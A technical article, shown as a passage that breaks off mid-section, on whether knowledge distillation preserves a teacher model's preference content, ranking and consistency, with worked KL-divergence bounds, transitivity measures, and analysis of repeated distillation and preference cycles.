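# Whether distillation preserves the consistency of a model's preferences

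## What distillation copies and what consistent preferences are

Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller and cheaper to run. Developers distil large language models into assistants and into judges, which compare other models' answers and pick the better one. Such a judge has preferences in the behavioural sense that, given two answers, it picks one more often than the other. A student could preserve these preferences in several ways. It could pick the same answers as its teacher, rank them in the same order, or contradict itself as rarely, but it might not do all three.

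Distilled models are now used every day in place of larger systems. In *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses*, Wang (2026) objects that researchers mostly judge these models by one headline score, and calls distillation a "lossy projection". Training brings the student close to the teacher on the outputs chosen for comparison, but constrains the rest of its behavior loosely or not at all. Consistency is an obvious candidate for what gets lost, because it depends on many answers taken together, while the usual training objective compares one answer at a time.

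### From scores to soft labels

A neural network that chooses among options first gives each option a raw score, its logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Here z_i is the logit of option i and T is the temperature, normally 1. Suppose a teacher assigns logits of 4, 2 and 1 to three replies, A, B and C. At T = 1 the probabilities are 84.4%, 11.4% and 4.2%. At T = 4 they become 48%, 29% and 23%. The order stays the same because, at a given temperature, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the gap between their logits: log(p_i / p_j) = (z_i − z_j) / T.

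Ordinary training would give the student only the answer "A", while standard distillation gives it the teacher's probabilities for all the options, called the soft label. *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (Hinton, Vinyals and Dean, 2015) argues that the probabilities of the options a network rejects hold much of what it has learned. For example, a network will rarely mistake a picture of a BMW for a garbage truck, but that mistake is still far more likely than mistaking it for a carrot. These probabilities are the valuable part for preferences because they show how the teacher ranks the options below its top choice and how large the gaps between them are.

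Very small probabilities have almost no influence on the loss, however. One handwritten 2 might have a chance of one in a million of being a 3 and one in a billion of being a 7. Hinton and colleagues therefore raised the temperature for both models during training, which makes such differences large enough to matter, and set the student back to T = 1 afterwards. The loss is the KL divergence between the softened probabilities of the teacher, p, and of the student, q:

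KL(p‖q) = Σ_i p_i log(p_i / q_i)

It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are equal. Hinton and colleagues wrote the loss as a cross-entropy, −Σ_i p_i log q_i, which differs from the KL divergence by the entropy of the teacher's probabilities. That entropy stays fixed while the student learns, so the two losses lead to the same student, as Song and Zheng (2026) note in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. Where the correct answer y is available, a second term can reward the student for giving it:

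L = (1 − λ) · T² · KL(p‖q) − λ · log q_y

The last probability is the student's at T = 1. The first term's gradients shrink as the temperature rises, and the factor T² offsets this. Hinton and colleagues got their best results with a small weight λ on the correct answers. If those answers are human judgements of quality, the second term pulls the student away from its teacher wherever the teacher disagrees with those judgements.

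The gradient of this loss on each student logit is (q_i − p_i) / T, so training lowers an option's logit when the student gives that option more probability than the teacher does, and raises it when the student gives it less. The loss has no term for the order of the options, but a student that matches the teacher's probabilities exactly also copies its ranking. Finding how close an imperfect match must be to preserve the ranking takes a separate calculation.

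An experiment by Hinton and colleagues on handwritten digits illustrates what soft labels convey. A large network made 67 errors on the test images and a smaller one made 146. When the smaller network was also trained to match the large one's soft labels, it made 74. The researchers then removed every 3 from the images used for distillation. The student still recognised most of the 1,010 threes in the test set, getting 133 wrong, and after they added a constant to its score for "3" it got only 14 wrong. The soft labels on other digits had taught it what a 3 looks like, but its score for "3" was consistently too low. Such an error moves an option down a ranking even when the student has learned nearly everything else about it.

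### Four training signals

Suppose a teacher model compares replies A and B and chooses A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%. The training signal determines what the student learns from this comparison.

When the target is the teacher's full probabilities, the student receives the pair (0.6, 0.4), which shows which option the teacher prefers and by how much. In a language model, the student receives probabilities over the entire vocabulary at every token (a word or piece of a word).

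Training on raw logits goes back to *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?* (Ba and Caruana, 2013), which trained shallow networks to reproduce the logits of deep ones by minimising the squared difference. The paper argued that probabilities hide information. For example, the logits 10, 20 and 30 give exactly the same probabilities as −10, 0 and 10. That information doesn't matter for preferences, because adding the same number to every logit changes no comparison. The weighting of errors matters more. Squared error on logits penalises a mistake about the worst option as much as an equal mistake about the best, whereas KL divergence at T = 1 gives almost no weight to mistakes about the worst option.

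The two methods are nearly equivalent at high temperature if the logits of both models average zero. The gradient of the KL loss then approaches (z_i − v_i) / (N T²), where v_i is the teacher's logit, z_i the student's, N the number of options and T the temperature. This is the gradient of squared-error logit matching, up to a constant factor. Hinton and colleagues warned that a teacher's very low logits may be mostly noise, since training hardly constrained them. Their smallest students, with 30 units in each layer, did best at temperatures between 2.5 and 4, which suggests that a student with little capacity learns better when the loss gives little weight to the options the teacher ranks lowest.

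Often the student gets only text. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, had a translation model search for a highly probable translation of each sentence, then trained a smaller model on the results as if they were correct. A student trained this way on the example above gets only "A", so a 60–40 preference looks the same as a 99–1 preference. Drawing many answers at random from the teacher would restore the margin, since about 60 in 100 would be "A". Kim and Rush considered random sampling but found that the single best translation worked well, although for German and English it held on average only 1.3% of the teacher's probability. Training on text is also practical because it doesn't require access to the teacher's probabilities, which many providers don't release.

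In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text and the teacher scores it. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023) used this method in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* because a student trained only on text written by others gets no guidance on how to continue after its own mistakes. Their students had 77 million to 800 million parameters, and a teacher of about 3 billion supplied next-token probabilities at each point in the students' text. On average, the students improved on their starting point by about twice as much as with older methods in summarisation and arithmetic, and by 1.7 times as much in translation.

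On-policy methods often use the reverse KL divergence, KL(q‖p), which averages over the student's choices instead of the teacher's. According to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026), the most common version scores only the token the student produced. If the student answers "B" 70% of the time and the teacher 40% of the time, each "B" scores log(0.4 / 0.7) = −0.56, which makes that answer less likely, and each "A" scores log(0.6 / 0.3) = +0.69, which makes it more likely. The average score over the student's answers is −0.18, which is the negative of the reverse KL divergence.

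On-policy training almost never scores an answer that the student almost never gives. Song and Zheng point out that suppressing a bad token does not teach the student which token should replace it. The student's own text hardly matters for a judge that replies with one word, but if the judge writes out its reasons first, its verdict depends on text that only on-policy training covers.

### Preferences as choice probabilities

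A model prefers A to B when P(A,B), the probability that it picks A when it must choose between them, is at least one half. *CurmElo*, a paper on ranking by forced choice, takes this rule from Block and Marschak. The rule defines preference by behaviour alone. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) also use "preference" for choices that look as if an ordering had produced them, without making any claim about the mechanism inside the model.

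Transitivity requires that a model which prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. If a model can compare every pair and its preferences are transitive, we can give each option a number so that the model always prefers the option with the higher number. Without transitivity, there is no such ranking for a student to preserve. A pairwise judge, which sees two options in one prompt, can violate transitivity, but a scoring model, which gives each option its own number, cannot as long as its comparisons follow from those numbers.

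Since choices are probabilistic, transitivity comes in several strengths. *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, a paper on human choice, sets out two of them. Both start from P(A,B) ≥ 0.5 and P(B,C) ≥ 0.5, and then require:

- weak stochastic transitivity: P(A,C) ≥ 0.5
- strong stochastic transitivity: P(A,C) ≥ max[P(A,B), P(B,C)]

A judge with P(A,B) = 0.7, P(B,C) = 0.8 and P(A,C) = 0.6 passes the weak test but fails the strong one. If P(A,C) were 0.3 instead, it would fail both, because it would prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. People often fail the strong test but rarely, if ever, fail the weak one.

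Chawla and colleagues found a preference cycle of this kind when they asked GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model, whom a runaway car should hit. It chose a male athlete over a male executive and the executive over an old woman, but the old woman over the athlete. When three options form a cycle, the one that enters a knockout last wins, so whoever sets the schedule decides the result.

A model's average choices can form a cycle even when each answer follows a transitive ordering. For example, if a model adopts the ordering A-B-C, B-C-A or C-A-B with equal chance on each occasion, P(A,B), P(B,C) and P(C,A) all equal two thirds. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* gives the condition that such mixtures must meet, P(A,B) + P(B,C) − P(A,C) ≤ 1, and notes that neither this condition nor weak stochastic transitivity implies the other. The three-ordering model meets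 the condition but violates weak stochastic transitivity, while a model with P(A,B) = P(B,C) = 0.9 and P(A,C) = 0.6 does the reverse.

*Aligning with Logic* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2024) measures transitivity by drawing random sets of K options and counting the share whose pairwise verdicts contain no cycle. This score should be compared with that of a judge that chooses at random between the options in each pair. With three options, two of the eight possible patterns of verdicts are cycles, so the random judge scores 75%. With five options, 120 of the 1,024 patterns are transitive, so it scores about 12%.

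Liu and colleagues measure two further properties. Order consistency, which they call commutativity, means giving the same verdict when the two options swap places in the prompt. A judge that picks whichever reply comes first lacks it. Negation consistency means that a judge that names A as the better reply also names B when asked which is worse. They score each property as the share of comparisons that pass.

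A model can score perfectly on one of these properties and zero on another. Suppose a judge always picks the option listed first, and the experimenter always lists the lower-numbered option first. Option 1 then beats every other option, option 2 beats every option except 1, and so on. The judge scores 100% on transitivity and zero on order consistency. Real models show milder versions of this, doing well on one property and poorly on another.

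### Content, order and consistency

Preference content is which option a model prefers in each pair, and the natural measure is the share of pairs on which the student and teacher make the same choice. Preference order is the ranking of the whole set of options. When a model's choices contain cycles, they don't determine a ranking, so Chawla and colleagues sort options by their average probability of winning. Consistency covers transitivity, order consistency and negation consistency, all of which a researcher can measure from the student alone.

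A student can keep nearly all of the content of its teacher's preferences and still lose their consistency. If the teacher ranks four replies A, B, C, D without contradiction, and the student agrees on every pair except that it prefers D to A, they agree on five of six pairs, or 83%. But two of the four possible triples are now cycles: A over B over D over A, and A over C over D over A. A student can also agree with its teacher on most pairs, never contradict itself, and still put every option in a different position. This happens if it swaps first place with second, third with fourth, and so on through a list of ten. It then agrees with the teacher on 40 of 45 pairs, but a user who wants only the best option gets the teacher's second choice.

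A student model can reproduce its teacher's ranking and still have inconsistent preferences. Suppose the teacher ranks A above B above C, and the student has P(A,B) = 0.9, P(B,C) = 0.9 and P(A,C) = 0.4, where P(X,Y) is the probability that it chooses X over Y. The student's average winning probabilities are 0.65 for A, 0.50 for B and 0.35 for C, which gives the teacher's ranking, but it prefers C to A when the two are compared directly.

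A student can be perfectly consistent even if its ranking is the reverse of the teacher's. It would pass every test of transitivity, order and negation, but its preference would differ from the teacher's on every pair.

### The assumption in iterated distillation and amplification

Paul Christiano proposed iterated distillation and amplification as a way to train AI systems that exceed human ability yet remain aligned with what people want. The scheme depends on a strong version of the claim that distillation preserves the consistency of a model's preferences. In the amplification step, a human works with many copies of a model, and together they make better decisions than the model could alone. Distillation then trains a new, faster model to reproduce those decisions. The new model becomes the human's assistant, and the process repeats.

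The scheme assumes that distillation robustly preserves alignment. If the overseer has the right aims, training must produce a faster agent that decides as the overseer would have, keeps everything important that the overseer values, and acquires no harmful aims of its own. The scheme doesn't specify a training method. Imitation is one candidate, so training with the KL loss is only one possible way to distill.

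This assumption is mainly about the content of preferences. Their consistency matters during amplification, when a human delegates comparisons to many copies of the model and combines the results. If the copies' verdicts form a cycle, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, the human's conclusion will depend on which comparisons are made and in what order. The student from one round also helps oversee the next, so an error rate that would be harmless in a single distillation can grow over many.

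## When a close match to the teacher keeps its ranking

Real students never match their teachers exactly. Whether a student keeps its teacher's ranking depends on the gaps between the teacher's scores for different options. The wider the gap between two options, the larger the error needed to reverse their order, so even a tiny error can reverse a near-tie.

### The margin condition

Suppose the teacher gives reply A the logit v_A and reply B the lower logit v_B, and each of the student's two logits is wrong by at most ε. At worst, the student scores A too low by ε and B too high by ε, which narrows the gap by 2ε. The student therefore keeps the teacher's order whenever

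ε < (v_A − v_B) / 2

A student that matches the teacher exactly (ε = 0) reproduces all of the teacher's pairwise comparisons, including any that form preference cycles.

The teacher that gave replies A, B and C the logits 4, 2 and 1 has a smallest margin of 1, so any student whose logits are each less than 0.5 from the teacher's ranks the replies in the same order. A student with logits of 4, 1.4 and 1.6 has errors of up to 0.6. It still ranks A first but puts C above B.

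The condition is sufficient but not necessary, because errors in the same direction cancel. A student that scores both options 10 logits too high still ranks them correctly. An error on only one option is more likely to change the ranking. The digit classifier that never saw a 3 during distillation worked best after Hinton and colleagues added 3.5 to its score for "3". If an option's score is 3.5 logits too low, it loses every comparison it should win by less than that, including preferences as strong as 97% to 3%.

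For a choice between two options, the logit margin is log[P(A,B) / (1 − P(A,B))]. A preference of 55% to 45% has a margin of 0.20 and is preserved if errors stay below 0.10, while one of 90% to 10% has a margin of 2.2 and is preserved if errors stay below 1.1. Long rankings require more accuracy than short ones. If ten replies span 3 logits from best to worst, at least two neighbours are within a third of a logit of each other, so errors must stay below about 0.17 to guarantee the whole order.

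Experiments on compressed models confirm that near-ties change first. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with copies stored at lower precision. Accuracy changed by no more than about 2%, yet up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong. Answers were most likely to change when the model's top two options had similar probabilities. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the average probability gap between the top two options for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model was 0.76 when it was right and 0.43 when it was wrong. One method of 4-bit compression changed 5.0% of its right answers and 13.2% of its wrong ones. But a compressed copy starts from the original model's weights and a student usually has its own, so the student's errors may be larger and more systematic.

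### How much divergence a reversal takes

Distillation usually minimises the KL divergence rather than the largest logit error, so the condition is more useful when stated in terms of KL divergence. The total variation (TV) links the two. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two models' probabilities, which is how much probability must move to turn one model's distribution into the other's.

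Let p be the teacher's probabilities, q the student's, and g = p_A − p_B the teacher's gap. If the student reverses the preference, q_B is at least as large as q_A, and therefore

g ≤ (p_A − q_A) + (q_B − p_B) ≤ 2 · TV

The first bracket is how much probability A loses, and the second is how much B gains. Neither can exceed the total probability that moves. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (Felicio, 2026) proves this for a model's top answer, and the same steps work for any two options.

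Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, states that TV² ≤ KL / 2. A reversal therefore needs a KL divergence of at least g² / 2, and the student keeps the order whenever

KL(p‖q) < g² / 2

The divergence is in nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The same threshold applies to the reverse KL divergence used in on-policy distillation, because total variation is the same in both directions.

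The smallest change that reverses a preference moves the two options' probabilities very slightly past equal and leaves every other option's probability unchanged. The table compares the exact size of this change with the threshold.

| Teacher's probabilities for the pair | Gap g | Threshold g²/2 | Exact cost in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 0.60 and 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
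| 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.125 | 0.131 |
| 0.90 and 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.320 | 0.368 |
| 0.002 and 0.001, among other options | 0.001 | 0.0000005 | 0.00017 |

The last row shows that training with this loss does very little to protect the order of unlikely options. The penalty for reversing a two-to-one preference is 0.057 nats when the two options are the only ones, but 0.00017 when together they hold 0.3% of the probability, because the penalty is proportional to their combined probability. Reverse KL raises the penalty for reversing the 0.90–0.10 preference to 0.51 nats, but leaves the penalty for the unlikely pair at 0.00017.

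A student can even be closer to its teacher in KL divergence than another student and still have a worse ranking. Guan, Cheng and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with image classifiers in *Enhancing Logits Distillation with Plug&Play Kendall's τ Ranking Loss*. In a hypothetical case, the teacher gives three options probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25. A student with 0.37, 0.38 and 0.25 has a divergence of only 0.0024 nats but ranks the second option first. A student with 0.55, 0.25 and 0.20 has a divergence of 0.046 nats, about 19 times as large, but keeps the teacher's order. Guan and colleagues add a term to the loss that rewards the correct order.

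### From one prompt to an average

Developers normally know the divergence only as an average over many prompts. Suppose the average is e, and the teacher's gap is at least g on every prompt. Each reversal takes at least g² / 2 nats, so if the student reverses a share s of the prompts, the average must be at least s · g² / 2. It follows that

s ≤ 2e / g²

With e = 0.01, the student can reverse the teacher's ranking on at most 50% of prompts with a gap of 0.2, 8% with a gap of 0.5 and 3% with a gap of 0.8. For a gap of 0.1 the formula gives 200%, so it sets no limit. If e is an average over a wider set of prompts, the formula limits reversals only as a share of that wider set, so the student could still reverse the ranking on every prompt in a small group with large gaps.

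Lowering the average divergence also reduces the possible reversals less than proportionally. If a teacher's gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a student's entire divergence goes into reversals, starting with the smallest gaps, then with e = 0.01 the student could reverse about 39% of the prompts, those with gaps below 0.39. With a tenth of that divergence, it could still reverse about 18%.

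Real models do much better than these worst cases. Felicio compared 19 open language models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies and counted how often the most likely next token changed. This rate was typically 16% of the maximum allowed by a similar bound based on total variation. It was close to the total variation itself, with a median ratio of 1.05, but grew only roughly as the square root of the KL divergence, so cutting the divergence to a quarter only about halves the rate. In one family of models, a training method designed for low-precision weights cut the divergence to 29–57% of its former level, but the rate of changed tokens fell only to 55–77% of its former level.

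Felicio also found that the same average divergence can mean very different numbers of changed tokens, with the conversion factor varying about fourfold across models and texts. When comparing results from different models and texts, ranking two compressed copies by KL divergence gave the wrong order 10.8% of the time, against 1.3% for total variation. The study did not test distillation, but it included 20 pairs in which a smaller model predicted the choices of a larger one from the same family, which is closer to the relation between student and teacher. Total variation predicted the rate of disagreement in these pairs with an average error of 3.6%.

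When a judge writes out its reasoning, a low average divergence per token can hide a large divergence on the verdict token. If the teacher favors one verdict by 90% to 10%, a divergence of about 0.37 nats on that token is enough to make the student favor the other. An average of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 0.37 over a 37-token response, so if all of it falls on the verdict token, the student could favor the opposite verdict in every response. Divergence was concentrated in Felicio's data on school mathematics problems, where most tokens were nearly certain and a few accounted for most of it. A developer who cares about verdicts should therefore measure agreement on them directly.

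All these limits apply only to prompts like those used to measure the divergence. Wang makes this explicit by defining the training objective as an average over the distillation prompts and the loss of a capability as an average over the prompts where it matters. If one kind of comparison makes up 1% of the training prompts, the student can have a divergence of 1 nat on it while the overall average stays near 0.01, and 1 nat is enough to reverse a preference of 99% to 1%. The average gives no limit for a kind of comparison that never appears in training. For example, a judge trained only on pairs with the stronger reply listed first is not guaranteed to reach the same verdict when that reply comes second.

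### What temperature changes

Temperature does not change the order of the options, but it changes how much each mistake adds to the loss. Suppose the teacher gives three options the probabilities 0.997, 0.002 and 0.001. At T = 1, reversing the last two adds about 1/4000 as much to the loss as reversing the first two. At T = 4 the fraction is about 1/190, and it approaches 1/80 as the temperature rises further.

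Kim, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing Kullback-Leibler Divergence and Mean Squared Error Loss in Knowledge Distillation*, derive what happens in that limit. For N options, with teacher logits v and student logits z, the gradient on the student's logit for option k, including the usual factor T², approaches

(1 / N²) · Σ_j [(z_k − z_j) − (v_k − v_j)]

Each term is the student's margin between two options minus the teacher's. So at high temperature, training corrects margins directly and weights every pair equally, however unlikely its options are. Reversing a pair with logit margin m adds m² / (4N) to the loss, regardless of where the pair is in the ranking.

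Hinton and colleagues assumed that both models' logits average zero when they derived the equivalence between distillation and logit matching. Kim and colleagues found that their students' average logits drifted from zero as the temperature rose. Chen, Wang and Chen (2021), in *Exploring the connection between knowledge distillation and logits matching*, showed that the equivalence needs only equal averages at the start of training, because the gradients on the logits always sum to zero. Adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change the ranking in any case.

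At the opposite extreme, as T approaches zero, the rescaled gradient depends only on the two models' top choices. Training lowers the student's score for its own top choice and raises its score for the teacher's, and the gradient vanishes when the two choices are the same. The student therefore learns nothing about the order of the other options or the size of any margin.

Kim and colleagues found that higher temperatures also made students more accurate. On a test with 100 image classes, one small network scored 72.9% at a temperature of 1, 75.2% at 20 and 75.5% when trained to match the teacher's logits directly. Low temperatures worked better when some training labels were wrong, so a close match to every logit is not always desirable. Both results concern accuracy, and a student can become more accurate without ranking the options more like its teacher.

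Temperature also changes the divergence, so the threshold g² / 2 is valid only if the gap and the divergence are measured at the same temperature. A preference of 90% to 10% at T = 1 becomes 63% to 37% at T = 4, and its threshold falls from 0.32 to 0.036 nats. A divergence of 0.05 nats would therefore guarantee that the student keeps the teacher's order if measured at T = 1, but not at T = 4.

Changing the temperature can change the order of answers longer than one token, because it preserves the order of the tokens at each step, but the probability of a whole answer is a product over several steps. Suppose a model starts with "x" 60% of the time and then chooses evenly between two endings, and otherwise starts with "y", which has only one ending. At T = 1, the "y" answer is the most likely at 40%, against 30% for each "x" answer. At T = 0.5, each "x" answer rises to about 35% and the "y"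 answer falls to 31%.

### When the student sees only part of the teacher's output

If the training data contain only the teacher's top answer, the loss depends only on how much probability the student gives that answer. Bassam, Zhu and Bian (2025) point out in *PLD* that rearranging the student's other logits leaves this loss unchanged. When the teacher picks the best of ten replies, for example, the student could rank the other nine in any of 362,880 orders and have the same loss.

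A pairwise judge loses less. If its training data include the teacher's verdict on every pair, they contain the teacher's complete order but not how strongly it prefers one option to another, so training pushes the student towards certainty even on near-ties. Sampling verdicts at random from the teacher's probabilities would avoid this, but near-ties need many samples. If the teacher prefers one option by 55% to 45%, it takes about 270 samples for the majority to favour that option 95% of the time. At 90% to 10%, three are enough.

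Anshumann, Zaidi and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Sparse Logit Sampling* that storing the teacher's full probabilities for a trillion tokens of text would take 128 petabytes with Llama 3's vocabulary. A common compromise is to store only the probabilities of the teacher's K most likely tokens. The stored tokens keep their order and ratios, but the loss pushes the probabilities of other tokens towards zero, which erases the order of those tokens and makes the student overconfident in the stored ones. In students with 300 million parameters, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.7% with full probabilities, 4.7% with the top 12 tokens and 10.6% with the top three.

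Anshumann and colleagues instead drew tokens at random according to the teacher's probabilities. This gives correct targets on average, even for rare tokens. With about 12 different tokens per position, the mismatch was 0.8%. The resulting gradient pointed within 4 degrees of the gradient from the full probabilities, while the top-12 gradient was 58 degrees off. But rare tokens seldom appear in these samples, so learning their order takes a lot of data.

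On-policy methods can have a different problem because many of them rescale each model's probabilities over the teacher's top k tokens to add up to one. Huang and Wei (2026), in *Tail-Aware Top-k On-Policy Distillation*, found that the student's total probability outside those tokens can then grow steadily during training. The loss can be zero when the student's top choice differs from the teacher's. Suppose the teacher gives three options probabilities of 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, and k is 2. A student with 0.25, 0.15 and 0.60 matches the teacher exactly on the first two after rescaling, yet it ranks the third option highest. Huang and Wei fix this by adding to the comparison one extra token that carries all the remaining probability.

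### Repeated distillation

When each student becomes the next teacher, as in iterated distillation and amplification, small losses can accumulate. Suppose each round reverses a share f of all pairs, chosen independently of earlier rounds. A pair agrees with the first teacher after the next round if it agreed before and the round leaves it alone, or if it disagreed and the round reverses it back. The agreement a_n after n rounds therefore follows

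a_(n+1) = a_n · (1 − f) + (1 − a_n) · f

Starting from full agreement, this gives

a_n = (1 + (1 − 2f)^n) / 2

If each round reverses 5% of pairs (f = 0.05), agreement falls to about 80% after five rounds and 67% after ten, and eventually approaches 50%, the level of chance. For agreement to stay at 95% or higher over ten rounds, each round can reverse at most about 0.5% of pairs.

The formula assumes that every pair is equally likely to reverse in every round, which is unrealistic because near-ties reverse most easily. Suppose 10% of pairs are near-ties that are equally likely to come out either way in each round, and the other 90% never change. Each round still reverses 5% of pairs on average, but agreement with the first teacher falls to 95% after the first round and stays there, so the formula is too pessimistic in this case.

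Errors from successive rounds of distillation add up when they point the same way. If every round adds an error of up to ε to each logit, the total error after n rounds can reach nε, and a preference is guaranteed to survive only if its logit margin exceeds 2nε. With ε = 0.1, one round preserves every preference stronger than 55% to 45%, but after five rounds the guarantee covers only preferences stronger than 73% to 27%. Random errors would partly cancel, but a steady bias, such as a shift toward longer replies in every round, would not.

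Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020), in *Self-Distillation Amplifies Regularization in Hilbert Space*, proved that repeated distillation can produce exactly this kind of systematic error. They studied self-distillation, in which teacher and student have the same architecture, for a form of regression that looks for the smoothest function that fits the data to within a set tolerance. Such a function is a weighted sum of simpler basis functions. Each round multiplies the weight of basis function k by

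d_k / (d_k + c)

where d_k is a fixed positive number for that function and c is a positive number that reflects the strength of the smoothing. The factor is always below one and is smallest for functions with a small d_k, so these fade first. If c stays at 0.1, a function with d = 1 keeps 62% of its weight after five rounds and one with d = 0.1 keeps 3%. Each new model can therefore represent less detail than the last.

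A ranking that depends on the fading detail will change. Suppose a scoring model gives reply A a score of 1.0, all from the function with d = 1. It gives reply B a score of 1.3, with 0.8 from that function and 0.5 from the one with d = 0.1. After one round B still leads, by 0.98 to 0.91, but after two rounds A leads by 0.83 to 0.79. A stays ahead in later rounds because the part of the score that favoured B keeps shrinking faster than the rest. Under the independence formula, by contrast, every reversed pair has a chance of returning to its original order.

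With enough rounds, the function in this theory becomes zero everywhere, so a scoring model would give every option the same score. Mobahi and colleagues also ran more than ten rounds of self-distillation on image classifiers. Accuracy on the training images fell over the rounds, while accuracy on new images rose and then fell. The proof covers only squared-error regression in which each model trains on the previous model's predictions for the same data, but the experiments showed a similar pattern with cross-entropy loss.

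Repeated distillation need not reduce accuracy if the original labels remain part of the training. *Understanding the Gains from Repeated Self-Distillation* (2024) analyses linear regression in which every round mixes the labels with the previous model's predictions. If each round uses the best mixture, a limited number of rounds reaches the lowest error that any number of rounds can achieve. This error is measured against the truth, so a student that corrects its first teacher's mistakes becomes more accurate but agrees with that teacher less.

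Margins may also shrink from one round to the next. *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing* (2020) argues that each generation is likely to be less confident in the correct answer than the one before. If all margins shrink in the same proportion, the order stays the same, as it does under a higher temperature. But with smaller margins, an error that was harmless in the first round can reverse a preference in the fifth, so f would rise over time.

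Experiments on chains of distilled models show that errors carry over from one model to the next. *Densely Guided Knowledge Distillation using Multiple Teacher Assistants* (2020) distilled a 10-layer image classifier into a 2-layer one through networks of 8, 6 and 4 layers. Neighbouring models shared more of their errors when each learned only from the one before it than when each learned from all the larger models at once. Using the first teacher in every round therefore seems to limit the build-up of errors.

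The loss per round can also shrink. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to favour owls, then ran ten rounds of distillation, each time training a fresh copy of the original model on the previous model's outputs. When asked to choose an animal, the first model mentioned owls in every answer. The rate fell to 55.6% after one round and 21.1% after ten, so each round after the first kept about 90% of the previous rate on average. These figures come from only three chains, two of which the researchers chose because their first models produced plenty of usable training data. They also measure how often a single preference appears rather than how the model ranks many options.

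## What happens to a teacher's preference cycles

A single set of probabilities cannot contain a preference cycle. If a teacher compares replies A, B and C in one prompt and assigns them 84%, 11% and 4%, the replies are ranked in that order. Cycles arise only across prompts. A pairwise judge needs three prompts to compare three replies (A against B, B against C and C against A), and it produces a new pair of probabilities each time.

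The standard loss adds up the KL divergences on these prompts:

L = KL(A against B) + KL(B against C) + KL(C against A)

Each term in the distillation loss depends on the teacher's and student's probabilities for a single prompt. A preference cycle involves answers to several prompts, so the loss neither rewards transitivity nor penalises cycles. Whether the student ends up with cycles depends on the teacher's cycles, the student's errors, and whether the student compares pairs or scores each option separately.

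### How errors create cycles

Suppose a pairwise teacher ranks A above B above C without contradiction, and the student reverses each pair independently with probability f. The student's verdicts form a cycle in two cases. It may reverse only the outer pair, A and C, which has probability f(1 − f)². Or it may reverse both neighbouring pairs and keep the outer one, which has probability f²(1 − f). The share of cyclic triples is the sum:

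f(1 − f)² + f²(1 − f) = f(1 − f)

The table gives this share for several levels of agreement, along with the share of five-option sets that contain no cycle at all.

| Agreement with the teacher on pairs | Cyclic triples | Sets of five with no cycle |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 94% |
| 95% | 5% | 74% |
| 90% | 9% | 55% |
| 80% | 16% | 31% |
| 50% (random answers) | 25% | 12% |

A student that matches 90% of a consistent teacher's pairwise choices therefore has a preference cycle in almost half of all sets of five options. The last row is the chance baseline. K options form K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so there are 2^(K(K−1)/2) possible outcomes, of which K! are transitive. Liu and colleagues give the number of outcomes as 2^K, but that would be only 32 for five options, fewer than the 120 possible rankings.

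If the teacher already has a share c of cyclic triples, the student's share is

f(1 − f) + c(1 − 2f)²

If 4% of a teacher's triples are cyclic and the student independently reverses 10% of the teacher's pairwise preferences at random, 11.6% of the student's triples are cyclic. Independent errors always move this share towards 25%, the level for random answers. If distillation starts from a perfectly consistent teacher and each round reverses 5% of pairs at random, 16% of triples are cyclic after five rounds.

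Real errors are not independent, because near-ties reverse most easily, and this leads to fewer cycles. Reversing one pair in a consistent ranking creates one cyclic triple for each option ranked between the two, so swapping neighbours creates none. If the student reverses each neighbouring pair in a triple 14% of the time and the outer pair 2% of the time, it still reverses 10% of pairs on average, but only 3.4% of triples become cyclic. Reversing two options that are far apart is rarer but creates more cycles. If a student's only error in a ranking of ten is to prefer the last option to the first, it agrees with its teacher on 44 of 45 pairs but has eight cyclic triples.

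Some researchers report the Kendall–Smith coefficient of consistency instead of the share of cyclic triples. It is 1 minus the number of cyclic triples divided by the maximum possible, so a judge without cycles scores 1. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) applies it to rankings by language models, and *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (Chatterjee and Bhattacharya, 2026) shows how to construct confidence intervals for it. The chance level depends on the number of options, and a judge that answers at random averages 0.5 with five options but 0.25 with ten.

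### A pairwise student can copy a cycle

A teacher with P(A,B) = 0.8, P(B,C) = 0.7 and P(C,A) = 0.6 has a strong cycle. A pairwise student answers each prompt separately, so it can match all three probabilities and bring the loss to zero. Breaking the cycle would raise the loss. The student would diverge least by reversing the weakest preference, C over A, which takes a divergence of about 0.02 nats on that prompt. A student that stays closer than this on all three prompts must also have the cycle.

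Random errors by the student break cycles more often than they break rankings, because reversing any one of a cycle's three pairs makes the triple transitive. If the student reverses each pair with probability f = 10%, 27% of the teacher's cyclic triples become transitive and 9% of its transitive triples become cyclic. But most of the teacher's triples are transitive, so the student usually gains more cycles than it loses.

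### A scoring student has to break it

The usual way to turn a scoring model's numbers, written s, into choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A,B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))

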